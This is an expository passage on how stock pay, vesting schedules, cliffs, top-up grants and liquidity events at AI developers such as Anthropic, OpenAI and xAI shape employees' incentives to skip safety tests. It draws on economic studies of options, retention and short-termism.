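A company can also try to hire people who care less about money. An interviewer might ask an applicant how she would feel if the company gave up a profitable product for the sake of its mission and her stock fell to zero. Hearing that this could happen may put off somebody who mainly wants to get rich. But the question is a poor test of her motives, because she can guess which answer will get her the job and give it without sacrificing anything. A past decision in which she gave up money for a principle would be better evidence.

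Paying staff in cash would more directly weaken the link between their pay and the company's value. *Amoral Drift* explains that young companies pay in equity largely because they have little else to offer. That reason is weaker for Anthropic. Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the private share sale alongside it. Paying its 5,300 employees $1.5 million each in cash, to match OpenAI's average stock pay in 2025, would cost about $8 billion a year. But Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of that total is due within a year.

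A company with less cash could borrow on unusual terms. One proposal is a bond that the company does not have to repay if it meets its social goals. Another is a cheap loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would reduce everyone else's percentage of the company. Either would give employees with stock a financial reason to defend the mission, because abandoning it would make their shares less valuable. According to *Amoral Drift*, the main obstacle is a shortage of investors willing to lend on such terms.

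The board does not have to pay everyone the same way. It could give stock to most engineers and pay mainly cash to the few people who can stop a launch to protect the public, for the same reason that Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake. Those people would have less reason to protect the company's value and might delay launches too readily, so somebody would need to review their decisions. They would also see their colleagues grow rich from stock they did not have, so the company might have to pay them a good deal more cash to keep them.

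## Choosing a vesting schedule

A board that pays an engineer in stock has to decide when the stock becomes hers. Companies set vesting schedules mostly to discourage people from leaving, but the schedule also determines how much an engineer still has at stake when a shortcut is discovered.

An engineer who resigns or is dismissed loses all her unvested stock. Separately, the value of any stock she holds, vested or not, rises and falls with the company's.

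Neither effect applies to shares she has already sold. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold $14 billion of shares by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). The staff will keep that money whatever happens to either company's reputation, unless a contract lets the company reclaim it.

Employees who cannot sell their equity can remain exposed to their employer's reputation even after they leave and can do little to protect it. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI after eight months with about $700,000 of equity that he considers overvalued but cannot sell.

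### One grant on three schedules

Suppose the engineer receives $4 million of stock that vests over four years, and skips the privacy test soon after she joins. The journalist's story appears at month 24. By then she has sold every vested share, and the share price has not moved. As before, skipping the test adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a scandal, and a scandal takes 5% off the company's value.

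| Share of the grant that vests each year | Unvested at month 24 | Expected loss from a lower share price | Expected loss if a scandal leads to her dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 22%, 12% (front-loaded) | $1.36 million | $340 | $6,800 |
| 25% a year, in monthly instalments | $2 million | $500 | $10,000 |
| 5%, 15%, 40%, 40% (back-loaded) | $3.2 million | $800 | $16,000 |

Moving her from the front-loaded schedule to the back-loaded one adds only $460 to her expected loss from a fall in the share price. Dismissal would cost her twenty times as much as the price fall, because she would lose all her unvested stock instead of 5% of its value. But even that loss, $16,000, is small beside the $200,000 she gains from skipping the test, and it applies only if she still works there and somebody traces the fault to her.

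The schedule matters far more when the company is likely to catch a shortcut quickly. Suppose she considers skipping the test two years into her grant. On the even schedule, a 10% chance of prompt dismissal costs her $200,000, as in the earlier example. The same chance costs her $136,000 on the front-loaded schedule and $320,000 on the back-loaded one, and only the $320,000 is clearly more than she gains by skipping the test.

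These figures are too high if a competitor would hire her and replace some of the lost stock. If it replaced half, even the back-loaded schedule would put only $160,000 at risk. The threat of dismissal also pushes her toward whatever her managers care about. If they dismiss people for missing launch dates, a large unvested grant gives her one more reason to skip the test.

Back-loading also makes recruitment harder. Someone who leaves after two years keeps $800,000 under the back-loaded schedule and $2 million under the even one. To match that $2 million, a company with the back-loaded schedule would have to grant $10 million of stock or pay the difference in cash.

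The size of each instalment has a smaller effect. Carpenter, Stanton and Wallace (2019), in *Employee Stock Option Exercise and Firm Cost*, analysed every option exercise by employees at 88 listed companies. They estimated that vesting monthly instead of annually makes an option worth 11% to 16% less, and so cheaper for the company, because employees can exercise it sooner and give up the chance of later gains. Annual vesting makes employees wait longer, but it also tempts them to make results look good just before the large instalment vests each year.

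### What large companies do now

Google uses the front-loaded schedule in the table for new grants, according to *Important Google Benefit Features and Dates*, a financial planner's 2025 guide. Google's stock used to vest evenly (*Amazon, Apple, Google*). Meta's RSUs vest in equal quarterly instalments over four years (*Important Meta Benefit Plan Features and Dates*). Amazon uses the back-loaded schedule, which Fearless Salary Negotiation's *Big Tech negotiation* compares with Google's.

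Google's engineers therefore have less unvested stock from their first grant after two years than they would at Meta or Amazon.

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, describes three RSU vesting schedules in its listing documents. On two of them, half the grant has vested after two years. The third runs for five years, with 20% vesting after the first year and the rest vesting every six months. At month 24, an engineer with a $4 million grant on that schedule would still have $2.4 million unvested, which is more than on Meta's schedule but less than on Amazon's.

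A company can also change vesting dates after it grants stock. In April 2026, SpaceX told employees that stock due to vest in May would vest in April instead. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO* (2026) reports that the company expected this to ease employees' worries about how much stock they could sell once it listed. A director who relies on unvested stock to keep employees careful should check who can change the vesting dates.

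### Yearly top-up grants

In the last month of any four-year schedule, an engineer has almost none of the first grant left to lose by resigning, however large it was. Many companies therefore add a smaller grant each year.

Suppose the engineer's $4 million vests evenly and she receives a $1 million top-up at the end of each year, also vesting over four years. Just after the second top-up, at month 24, she has $3.75 million unvested, compared with $2 million without the top-ups. At month 48 she has $2.5 million instead of nothing. For harm that takes two years to surface, regular top-ups of this size make about as much difference as moving from Meta's schedule to Amazon's.

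Managers usually decide which employees get large top-up stock grants. If they reward fast launches, the grants become another reward for speed, and an engineer may care more about next year's grant than about the stock she already has. A board that wants top-ups to encourage longer-term thinking could give everyone at the same level the same amount, or base the amount partly on how earlier releases turned out.

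Some companies have gone further and replaced the multi-year grant with a new one each year. Stripe, a payments company, and Lyft, a taxi service, let whole awards vest within one year, as Varnham O'Regan and Krouse reported in *Stripe and Lyft Speed Up Equity Payouts to First Year*. An engineer who receives $1 million a year this way never has more than $1 million unvested, and has almost nothing unvested just before the next grant.

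Experts told Insider that faster vesting gives companies more control over later grants, which they can link to performance. It also makes people less likely to stay in a job they dislike just to collect their stock. Both arguments have some merit, but linking each year's stock to that year's performance would make a short-sighted engineer even more short-sighted.

### Cliffs

A cliff delays the start of vesting without changing the later dates. *Vesting*, a guide from the share-records company Carta, describes a one-year cliff as standard at start-ups. With that cliff, an engineer on the even schedule would receive $1 million at month 12 and monthly instalments after that. If the company dismissed her at month 11, she would forfeit about $917,000 that would have vested without the cliff.

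By month 24, an employee has as much unvested stock with a cliff as without one, so cliffs do very little about harm that takes two years to appear. They mainly keep people who leave early from collecting stock.

Several AI developers have shortened their vesting cliffs. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was eliminating the cliff (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, would have received no equity under a twelve-month cliff.

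Elon Musk's xAI shortened its vesting period for new hires in the third quarter of 2025. One schedule that SpaceX lists vests 12.5% of an RSU grant after six months. This schedule may be the result of xAI's change, but SpaceX does not say which staff it applies to. Anthropic's cliff was six months in September 2026, according to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned after four months (interviewed in Mills 2026, *Scoop*).

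### Why OpenAI dropped its cliff

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the change would let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any equity. This is a sensible aim, because a researcher in her fifth month may avoid an uncertain project if failure could mean losing both her job and her first stock.

But removing a six-month cliff reduces that danger only slightly. If OpenAI dismissed someone with a $4 million grant at month 5, she would now keep about $417,000 and still lose nearly $3.6 million. The $417,000 might matter a lot to her, but she would still have most of her financial reason to fear dismissal.

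OpenAI could also have protected employees it dismissed without misconduct by letting their stock vest for the months they had worked, while keeping the cliff for people who quit. Removing the cliff for everyone also made its offers more attractive to people unsure how long they would stay. Competition for staff explains this choice better than the reason Simo gave.

Competitors were already offering similar terms. Stock at Google and Meta starts vesting within the first month or quarter, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Equity 101 for Software Engineers at Big Tech and Startups*. Employees can sell it on the stock market as soon as it vests. In August 2025, after Meta had tried to recruit its staff, OpenAI gave some of its top researchers and engineers one-time bonuses, some worth millions of dollars.

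When xAI shortened its vesting schedule, its hiring managers had been struggling to persuade candidates even to come to interviews, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI scraps six-month equity cliff for new hires as AI talent war*. People involved in hiring said that candidates accepted more of xAI's offers after the change. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from vesting.

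Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, infers that OpenAI is more worried about missing out on top researchers than about one leaving after six months with a large sum. He expects most start-ups to keep their cliffs, partly because their stock is much harder to sell than OpenAI's.

Competition is therefore the better-supported explanation, although the change may have served both purposes. OpenAI's records could help test Simo's explanation. If the company rarely dismissed anyone in their first six months, the cliff was a small threat, and removing it probably did little to encourage bold research. If new staff began to propose more uncertain projects in 2026 while longer-serving colleagues did not, that would support her explanation.

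A board also needs to know which risks it is encouraging. Shareholders may want researchers to try ideas that will probably fail, because a failed experiment costs little and a success may be worth billions. They do not want engineers to release models without testing them. Removing a vesting cliff makes employees a little less afraid to do either, so the company needs another way to discourage untested releases.

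### Whether unvested stock keeps people

The best evidence on ordinary employees suggests that unvested stock delays departures more than it prevents them. In *The Option to Quit*, Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018) tracked staff turnover at a large number of workplaces after companies granted many of their employees options, which typically took three years to vest.

During those years, annual turnover fell by about 2% of the workforce. (The online summary gives the quarterly fall as 0.005%, which must be an error for 0.5%.) If 20% of staff normally leave each year and half of them hold options, about a fifth fewer option holders left.

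To check whether companies had simply granted options when staff were likely to stay anyway, Aldatmaz and colleagues looked at how the stock market performed after each grant. Turnover fell only if the market had done well, when the unvested options would have been worth something. A strong market usually brings more job offers from other companies too, so a shortage of other jobs is unlikely to explain the fall in turnover.

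In the fourth year, once the options had probably vested, turnover rose and offset 87% of the earlier reduction. Most of the employees who had stayed for the options seem to have left once they had their money.

Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, found the same pattern in records of individual employees. The timing of vesting dates was partly random, which makes it easier to separate their effect from other reasons for leaving. Option holders' rate of quitting rose by 88% to 239% shortly after vesting. If 1% would normally quit in a month, roughly 2% to 3.4% would quit in a month just after vesting. The rise was larger for people with more valuable options, and there was no such rise in involuntary departures. The options delayed departures by three to five months.

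*The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) examines which executives left after 723 companies let their executives' existing options vest immediately. The companies did this because a new American accounting rule was about to make them count the cost of unvested options against their profits.

The companies that chose early vesting may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected departures. However, their deadlines depended on when their financial years ended, which they had fixed long before. Some had to act in 2005 and others in 2006, and before the rule both groups had lost chief executives at the same rate. Departures then rose in the first group and, a year later, in the second, so the early vesting probably caused the increase.

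On average, chief executives' options vested 19 months sooner, and those who left could keep an extra $0.8 million, about a year of their stock pay. Where the share of options that companies accelerated was one standard deviation higher, voluntary turnover among chief executives rose from 5% to 21.2%, and turnover in a wider group of top executives rose from 8.8% to 21.3%. These companies lost an average of 1.5% of their value, or $29 million, when a chief executive's departure was announced.

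The effect might be larger among AI researchers, who have a great deal of stock and many other job offers, or smaller, because a competitor that badly wants a researcher can pay for whatever she leaves behind. Chief executives are also a poor guide to other employees because one engineer's departure rarely moves a share price. Faster vesting may also change how executives run a company. Ladika and Sautner (2019), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, found that chief executives cut investment after the same change.

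Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to GTMnow's *How Startup Equity Works* (2026), so at least 82% had joined within the previous 21 months. If their first grants vest evenly over four years, more than half of each was still unvested. Those grants will finish vesting in 2029 and 2030, and departures may rise then unless top-up grants have replaced them.

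Keeping an engineer longer helps with reputational risk mainly because the company can still question or dismiss her when harm appears, and she can help repair the fault. But if a scandal emerges two years after the shortcut that caused it, delaying her departure by three to five months will seldom mean she is still there. The delay also doesn't make her more careful in the meantime.

Unvested stock may do more to stop many people from leaving at once. *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) models a company in which each departure of a skilled employee harms the company's prospects and so encourages others to leave. Unvested stock slows these departures because those who leave forfeit theirs, which gives those who stay a larger share of the company.

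For example, suppose a company has 1,000 shares, including 100 that staff are waiting to receive. If half of those staff leave, 950 shares remain, and each share's claim on the company grows by about 5%. This compensates those who stay only if the departures reduce the company's value by no more than 5%. An AI developer that lost half its researchers would probably lose much more value than that. Hoffmann and Vladimirov also found that giving identical workers different mixes of fixed and variable pay can help by making it more certain that a core group will remain.

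### When a deal takes the leaders but not the company

All these schedules depend on the employer still being worth something when the stock vests, and a company's value can change quickly. For example, OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, a company of about 250 people that makes an AI coding tool, for $3 billion, but the purchase fell through in July 2025.

Google then agreed to pay roughly $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of its researchers. The licence was not exclusive, and Google took no stake in the company, according to ETCentric's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf Following Google Licensing Deal*.

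Many option agreements make unvested options vest early if another company buys the employer. Walker's *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* (2025), written before anyone knew who would be paid, explains why this protection might fail. If the other company licenses the employer's technology instead of buying the employer, the options do not vest early. The licence fee then goes to shareholders as a dividend, and employees receive nothing for options that have not vested or that they have not yet used to buy shares.

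Windsurf employees hired in the year before Google's deal received nothing from it, according to people cited in *More details emerge on how Windsurf’s VCs and founders got paid*, although the founders and outside investors did well.

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer is halfway through vesting a $4 million grant when the company licenses its technology and pays out 80% of its value to shareholders. She gets no dividend on her unvested $2 million, which is now worth $400,000. She has little left to lose by resigning or from a later scandal, and the leaders who approved the company's releases already work elsewhere.

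Cognition, another maker of AI coding software, agreed to buy what remained of Windsurf within days. Cognition's chief executive promised that every Windsurf employee would share in the proceeds, and that the company would waive cliffs and fully accelerate vesting for their work to date (Wu, 2025, *Cognition’s acquisition of Windsurf*). Cognition did not disclose the price, so outsiders cannot tell how much this was worth to a recent hire. The staff also depended on a new buyer's goodwill, which a board cannot promise in advance.

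SpaceX's purchase of xAI was more conventional. SpaceX exchanged each unvested xAI RSU for 0.1433 SpaceX RSUs, and xAI's options kept their vesting dates. Staff still had equity left to vest, although its value now depends on SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses as well as AI.

To prepare for a deal like Google's, a board can write into the grant agreement that a licence of the company's main technology counts as a sale if the top executives leave at the same time, so that unvested stock vests at once. But employees could then sell everything, and would lose nothing if one of their models caused a scandal a month later. Alternatively, the company could set aside the dividend on unvested stock and pay it out on the original vesting dates. In the example, the engineer would have $1.6 million in cash still to come as well as her $400,000 of stock, and she would lose both if the company dismissed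 her for skipping a test.

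## Checking whether stock pay changes how ordinary employees work

If the engineer holds $4 million of stock in a $1 trillion company and her work adds $1 million to the company's value, she gains only $4. An article about the economist Paul Oyer from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2001) gives a similar example, in which a new graduate creates $1 million of value at a multibillion-dollar company and his options may gain less than a dollar.

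Companies still give stock to thousands of people in this position. Either the companies get something other than harder work in return, or stock affects people in a way that is not counted in this arithmetic.

### The case against an effect on effort

*Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (Oyer and Schaefer, 2004) examines what middle managers received at 216 companies that gave options to most of their staff. The data came from a survey in 2000 by the National Center for Employee Ownership, a non-profit that informs its members about the subject.

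Oyer and Schaefer worked backwards from the size of the option grants. If a company has chosen the most profitable size, one more option would produce extra work worth exactly what the company must pay the manager for bearing the extra risk. That payment depends on how much the share price moves and how much people dislike risk, and economists have estimates of both. Oyer and Schaefer used these to calculate how much extra work the options would have to produce, and how little effort that work must take for a manager to do it for a tiny share of the proceeds.

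| Company | Value of a manager's options | Extra output needed per year | Cost of the effort to the manager per year | Cost of the risk to the manager per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 employees | $52,000 | $10,200 | $2.60 | $4,600 |
| Median of the sample | $92,000 | $8,710 | $1.00 | $2,760 |
| More than 10,000 employees | $272,000 | $63,500 | 2.3 cents | $22,600 |

Oyer and Schaefer did not believe that companies were leaving such easy and valuable work undone. A company that could gain $63,500 from a few cents' worth of effort would surely find a cheaper way to get it, such as asking the manager's boss to judge her work and reward her directly. In an earlier draft, Oyer and Schaefer (2001) concluded that options have trivial incentive effects on employees below the top executives in any company with about ten or more workers.

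As the one exception, they allowed that options can be a sensible incentive if an employee's action greatly affects the company's value, requires very little sacrifice from her, and is extremely hard for the company to observe. Skipping the privacy test affects the company's value and is hard to observe, but running the test costs the engineer $200,000 in expected gains from promotion. A smaller precaution fits the exception better. Suppose she notices an odd answer from the model, and an hour's investigation would lower the chance of a scandal by 0.5 percentage points. With $4 million of stock, she gains $1,000 on average from that hour, a high hourly rate even for an AI engineer. Stock may therefore encourage small acts of care that do not delay a launch.

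### Optimistic recruits and rising salaries

Even if options do not make people work harder, a company may use them to attract recruits who are optimistic about its shares and mind risk less. Oyer and Schaefer compared each manager's package with an all-cash one that would have cost the company the same. At three of the four companies they describe in detail, a manager with an ordinary dislike of risk who expected the shares to rise by 10% a year would have preferred cash. A manager who minded risk less and expected 25% a year would have preferred the options at 205 of the 216 companies. A company whose options appeal to optimists in this way can pay them less than it would have to pay in cash, and it gains further if they also work harder.

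Oyer and Schaefer found that a shortage of cash, though a common explanation, does not fully explain why young companies pay in stock. Employees dislike risk more than professional investors do, so they should demand a higher return for financing the company. Paying them in stock is a cheap way to raise money only if they are more optimistic than the investors.

A drawback of this kind of recruitment for an AI developer is that people who expect the company to do very well may also think a scandal unlikely. The possible loss on their stock would then worry them less than the earlier calculations assume. But optimists also have more reason to keep shares they could sell, which leaves them with more to lose later.

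The other explanation is that stock adjusts an employee's pay to what competitors would offer her. Oyer modeled this in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* (2004). Suppose a company promises an employee $100,000 in cash if she stays for four years. If the industry booms, competitors may offer her so much more that she leaves anyway. If it had promised her options instead, they would have risen in value with the boom, so she would have more to lose by leaving. In a slump the options would be worth less, and the company would save money without cutting anyone's salary.

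This works even if stock doesn't change how anyone does their job. Oyer and Schaefer calculated that it could justify the options at 134 of the 216 companies even if replacing staff cost almost nothing, provided that managers did not mind risk much and that market salaries rose or fell by roughly $2,000 to $20,000 within a short time. The turnover studies consistently found that unvested stock delays departures.

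Unlike an industry slump, a scandal at one company lowers its share price while competitors keep making the same offers. The company's stock therefore gives employees the least reason to stay just when it needs them to repair the model.

Oyer and Schaefer also looked at 798 listed companies to see which ones gave options widely. Options were more common where share prices were volatile, although under Holmström's formula they should be rarer there, because pay should depend less on results that contain more luck. A company whose monthly volatility was 10 percentage points higher was about 13 percentage points more likely to have a broad plan, and volatility across the whole industry explained most of the pattern. This is what the model of outside offers predicts. The comparison is not decisive because employees' effort may matter more at volatile companies, as Oyer and Schaefer acknowledge.

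### Evidence of better performance

Other economists have compared companies' results directly, and several have found an effect. In *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance*, Hochberg and Lindsey (2010) studied options held by employees below the top executives at companies in the S&P 500 and the two S&P indices of smaller companies from 1997 to 2004. They measured how much the average employee's options gained when the share price rose, then looked at the company's later return on assets (its profit as a percentage of everything it owns).

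According to NCEO's *New Study Shows Broad-Based Stock Option Plans Improve Performance*, companies with strong option incentives (at the 75th percentile) had a return on assets 0.17 percentage points higher than companies with weak ones (at the 25th). For a company with $10 billion of assets, that is $17 million a year. The effect appeared only in the half of the sample with fewer employees, and only at companies that seemed to grant options widely.

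Successful companies may simply give out more options, so Hochberg and Lindsey used instrumental variables, a method that relies on factors that influence a company's option grants but should not affect its performance in any other way. Their result depends on that assumption. They also inferred which companies had broad plans by comparing top executives' grants with the total, so they will have misclassified some.

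The evidence on share plans is similar. In the United States, an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) holds company shares in a trust for employees. *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership* (Kim and Ouimet, 2014) found that plans with less than 5% of the company's shares benefited both employees and shareholders at companies of moderate size. The gains were weaker at companies with many employees. Larger plans did little on average, partly because companies often set them up for other reasons, such as saving cash or fending off a takeover. Anthropic's employees hold about 16% of the company in options and RSUs, so the result for small plans may not apply to them.

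The most recent study, *Employee Share Ownership, Management Practices, and Labor Productivity* (Kurtulus and colleagues, 2026), uses census and pension records to compare American factories with and without employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs). In 2015, after allowing for differences in management, equipment and industry, productivity was up 5.6% to 6.7% at about 600 factories that had adopted a plan after 2010. The gain was 12.9% at factories that also kept group bonuses throughout, according to NCEO's *Research on Federal Datasets Finds Employee Ownership Companies More Productive*. But owners choose when to set up a plan, and may do so when they already expect the business to improve.

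The same research links each extra $100,000 of plan assets per employee to about 26% higher productivity. Part of this link probably arises because higher productivity makes a company's shares worth more. Extending the figure to AI developers would also be a mistake, because it would imply that $4 million of stock makes an engineer more than ten times as productive.

NCEO describes a review of 102 studies, covering 56,984 companies, that found an average correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and company performance. Ownership therefore accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in performance (0.04 squared).

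When a company's share price falls far below the exercise price of its options, the options give staff little incentive, and some companies respond by lowering the exercise price. NASPP (2010), an association for people who run stock plans, describes a study by Aboody, Johnson and Kasznik of more than 1,300 companies whose shares had fallen by at least 30% in a year between 1990 and 1996. The researchers found that performance improved after companies repriced executives' options, but they found no such improvement after companies repriced other employees' options. This supports the sceptics, although companies in that much trouble may not be typical.

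### Colleagues who watch each other

Hochberg and Lindsey explain their results by arguing that stock leads colleagues to cooperate and to watch each other's work (what economists call mutual monitoring). Colleagues often see things a manager cannot, such as an engineer choosing an easy version of a test.

In the running example, a colleague with $4 million of stock also expects to lose $1,000 if the engineer skips the test. Objecting would mean only an awkward conversation, so that loss can be enough to make the colleague speak up. It is far too small to change the engineer's own choice, because running the test would cost her $200,000. But if she believes that a colleague might tell their manager, giving her a 10% chance of losing her job and $2 million of unvested stock, she no longer gains by skipping the test.

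The effect should weaken as a company grows. If 20 employees split 16% of a company equally, each owns 0.8%, so preventing a $1 million loss is worth $8,000 to each of them. If 5,000 employees split the same 16%, it is worth $32 to each. People in a large company also understand less of what their colleagues do, and can more easily assume that somebody else will object. But an engineer's team may still have only ten people, who can watch her as closely as they could at a start-up.

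The studies found larger gains at smaller companies, which fits this account. But it also fits simpler explanations, since each person in a small company has more influence on profits and managers can see more of what everyone does. Company accounts and factory records cannot show whether anyone corrected a colleague.

Colleagues who watch each other may not watch for the right things. If the whole team's bonus depends on the launch date, they may pressure an engineer who insists on a test that could delay it. They may also discourage each other from reporting problems that would lower the share price.

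### Inventiveness is not the same as care

Chang, Fu and colleagues (2015), in *Non-executive employee stock options and corporate innovation*, found that stock options for ordinary staff increased innovation. Companies with more valuable options per employee had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often, according to a summary by Cambridge Judge Business School (2016). The effect was stronger where free riding was weaker, where most employees received options, and where the options took longer to expire.

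Chang and colleagues concluded that options worked mainly by encouraging people to take risks, and less by rewarding them for good performance. Options encourage risk because their holders gain when the share price rises but do not share in the losses when it falls. For example, an employee might have an option to buy a share for $10, its current price. A safe project would raise the price to $11, while a gamble would have an even chance of raising it to $20 or making the share worthless. Shareholders would prefer the safe project, because the gamble would leave the share worth $10 on average. The employee would make $1 on the option from the safe project but $5 on average from the gamble.

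The same incentive can lead employees to try bold ideas or to release an untested model, and a higher patent count does not show which of these risks they are taking. Innovation was higher where options lasted longer, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that employees respond to the time horizon of their pay.

Shares seem to work differently from options. Bova, Kolev and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Executive Employee Ownership and Corporate Risk*, found that companies took less risk where ordinary employees held more stock. This is more relevant to AI developers than the findings on options, because they increasingly pay in RSUs and Anthropic's options behave almost like shares. However, the link may exist because employees are happier to hold stock in stable companies, and a company can also lower its risk by turning down good projects.

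Measures of output are even less informative about reputation. Kurtulus and colleagues measured productivity as the value of goods shipped or in stock per hour worked. A factory that dropped its safety checks would score higher on this measure until something went wrong. Gains in output could therefore come from more care, more shortcuts, or longer hours.

### What is different at an AI developer

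AI developers have very few employees for their value, and those employees own a lot of stock. Both facts should make stock a stronger incentive than it was at the companies in Oyer and Schaefer's survey, but perhaps not by much. The median company there had 180 employees, and the median manager's options were worth $92,000. If a manager did her job so badly that the company lost one 180th of its value, she would lose about $511. An engineer with $4 million of stock at a company with 5,000 employees would lose $800 if the company lost one 5,000th of its value. An Anthropic employee with the average holding of $44 million would lose about $8,300 to $8,800 if the company lost one employee's share of its value, which is more noticeable but still small compared with her pay.

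A few employees' decisions matter far more than the average of one 5,000th. An engineer who can approve or stop the release of a major model may affect several per cent of the company's value, so her stock gives her a much stronger reason to be careful than the same amount gives a colleague who maintains internal software.

Rapid growth makes mutual monitoring harder. Anthropic's staff increased more than fivefold in 21 months, so most employees have had little time to learn whose results need checking. Newcomers usually have less stock than early employees and may hesitate to challenge them.

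Sudden wealth could make an employee less careful or more careful. Someone with $44 million can live comfortably after losing 5% of it, so the possible loss may hardly worry her. But a promotion worth $1 million will not change her life either, so she has less reason to skip the test. If she keeps working, it is probably because she enjoys the work, wants status or believes in the company's purpose, and any of these may influence her more than her next stock grant.

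None of the studies discussed here covers AI developers, and none measures how carefully employees tested a product or whether they reported faults. A company could find out more from its own records. Suppose it offers $1 million of stock each to two similar engineers doing the same job, one just before a funding round doubles the share price and the other just after. The first soon has $2 million of stock, twice as much as the second. The company could compare many such pairs to see how often each group waived tests or found faults in their own work before release.

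If engineers with less stock waived 10% of tests and those with more waived 8%, a comparison would need about 3,200 tests from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if a few engineers accounted for most of the waivers. An AI developer that records thousands of test decisions a year could run this comparison without changing anybody's pay.

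## Checking what happens around the dates when shares vest or can be sold

If stock changes how people behave, the change should be easiest to see just before they can sell it. An engineer who will sell next month cares about next month's share price, while one who must wait three years also has to think about what investors will know by then. Economists have studied chief executives this way, using the dates when their shares vest. Tender offers and Anthropic's staged lock-up now create similar dates for thousands of ordinary employees.

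### Why managers care too much about today's price

The economist Jeremy Stein showed in 1989 that managers may damage a company for the sake of today's share price even when investors aren't fooled. In his model, a manager can raise this year's profit by borrowing from the future, for example by cutting research that would have paid off. The company loses more later than it gains now. Investors cannot see the borrowing, but they understand managers' incentives and can work out how much of it occurs.

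Suppose every manager adds $10 million to this year's profit at a cost of $12 million next year. A company that really earned $100 million reports $110 million, and investors, who expect this, subtract $10 million and value the company correctly. If one manager stops borrowing from next year's profit, she reports $100 million, but investors still subtract $10 million. If they value companies at 20 times profit, they undervalue hers by $200 million until they learn the truth. A manager who cares enough about today's price will therefore keep borrowing, and each company loses $2 million without misleading investors. Holmström's rat race among employees works the same way.

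How much a manager cares about today's price depends on how much stock she is about to sell:

*short-term incentive = value of all her stock × fraction she expects to sell now*

For a chief executive with $100 million of stock, a temporary 1% rise in the price is worth $20,000 if she sells 2% of her stock this quarter and $500,000 if she sells half. The stock she keeps gives her the opposite incentive, because its price will eventually reflect the damage done to produce the rise.

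Safety tests fit the model fairly well. Cutting them speeds up this quarter's launches, and investors find out about the faults later.

### What chief executives do when their shares vest

This idea is hard to test because executives choose when to sell. A chief executive who privately expects bad news may sell her shares and cut investment for the same reason, even if the sale has no effect on the cut. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen therefore looked at the shares and options due to vest in each quarter in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2016). Boards had mostly fixed the vesting dates several years earlier, so they were unlikely to depend on the company's current prospects. Executives also know the dates in advance and can prepare for them.

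Vesting led to sales. When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold $140,000 more stock in the same quarter, or 16% of average sales. Growth in spending on research, equipment and buildings also slowed, by an annualised 0.2% of the company's total assets, or 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. For a company with $10 billion of assets, that is about $20 million a year.

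The other results suggest how executives gained from this. In quarters when more stock vested, analysts raised their profit forecasts and companies were more likely to publish good news about expected profits. Chief executives concentrated their share sales in a short period just after the good news. Companies were also more likely to beat analysts' forecasts by a narrow margin, but not by a wide one.

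Edmans and colleagues considered two innocent explanations. Boards might schedule vesting for quarters in which the company will have few good projects. That would require remarkable foresight, and the result held when the researchers counted only grants that were at least two years old. Alternatively, executives who usually spend too much might become more disciplined when they care about the share price. They should then cut other waste too, but the researchers found no change in operating costs relative to sales. The cuts also tended to be smaller where executives had more to lose from short-sightedness, for example when they were young and had long careers ahead of them.

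These checks make the innocent explanations less likely but don't rule them out, because nobody could observe what the cancelled projects would have earned, and some were probably worth cancelling.

Ladika and Sautner found that chief executives cut investment after their options vested early, which supports the same conclusion. Their study covers a single event with an unusually clear cause, while Edmans and colleagues estimated how investment responds to ordinary vesting dates over several years.

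### Buybacks and acquisitions

To find out whether these decisions harm shareholders, *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2019) examines share buybacks and acquisitions, whose results are easier to measure. A company that buys back its own shares gets a bargain if the price later rises and wastes money if it falls. An acquisition has a clear announcement date and is often so large that later returns on the acquirer's shares depend heavily on it.

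The study covers American companies from 2006 to 2015. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting stock raised the chance of a buyback in a given quarter from 37.5% to 38.7%, and the chance of an acquisition from 15.8% to 16.4%. The same increase was associated with higher returns around the buyback or acquisition and lower returns afterwards.

| Period | Change in annual return, buybacks | Change in annual return, acquisitions |
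|---|---|---|
| Two quarters around the event | +0.61 points | +1.47 points |
| First year after | −1.11 points | −0.79 points |
| Second year after | −0.75 points | −0.37 points (not significant) |
| Third year after | | −0.73 points |
| Fourth year after | | −0.62 points |

Because the first row covers only half a year, the actual gain around an acquisition is about 0.7%. Shareholders who keep their shares for the next four years lose about 2.5%. Chief executives also tended to sell their own shares soon after announcing a buyback, which they would have had no reason to do if they had thought the shares were cheap.

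One acquisition in the study resembles a reputational scandal. Bazaarvoice, a software company, bought its closest competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012, and its shares rose above $20. Executives had written privately that the deal would leave them with "literally, no other competitors", so they had good reason to expect trouble. The American government did not bring an antitrust case until January 2013, and in those seven months the company's officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. Bazaarvoice then had to sell PowerReviews, and its shares fell below $7.

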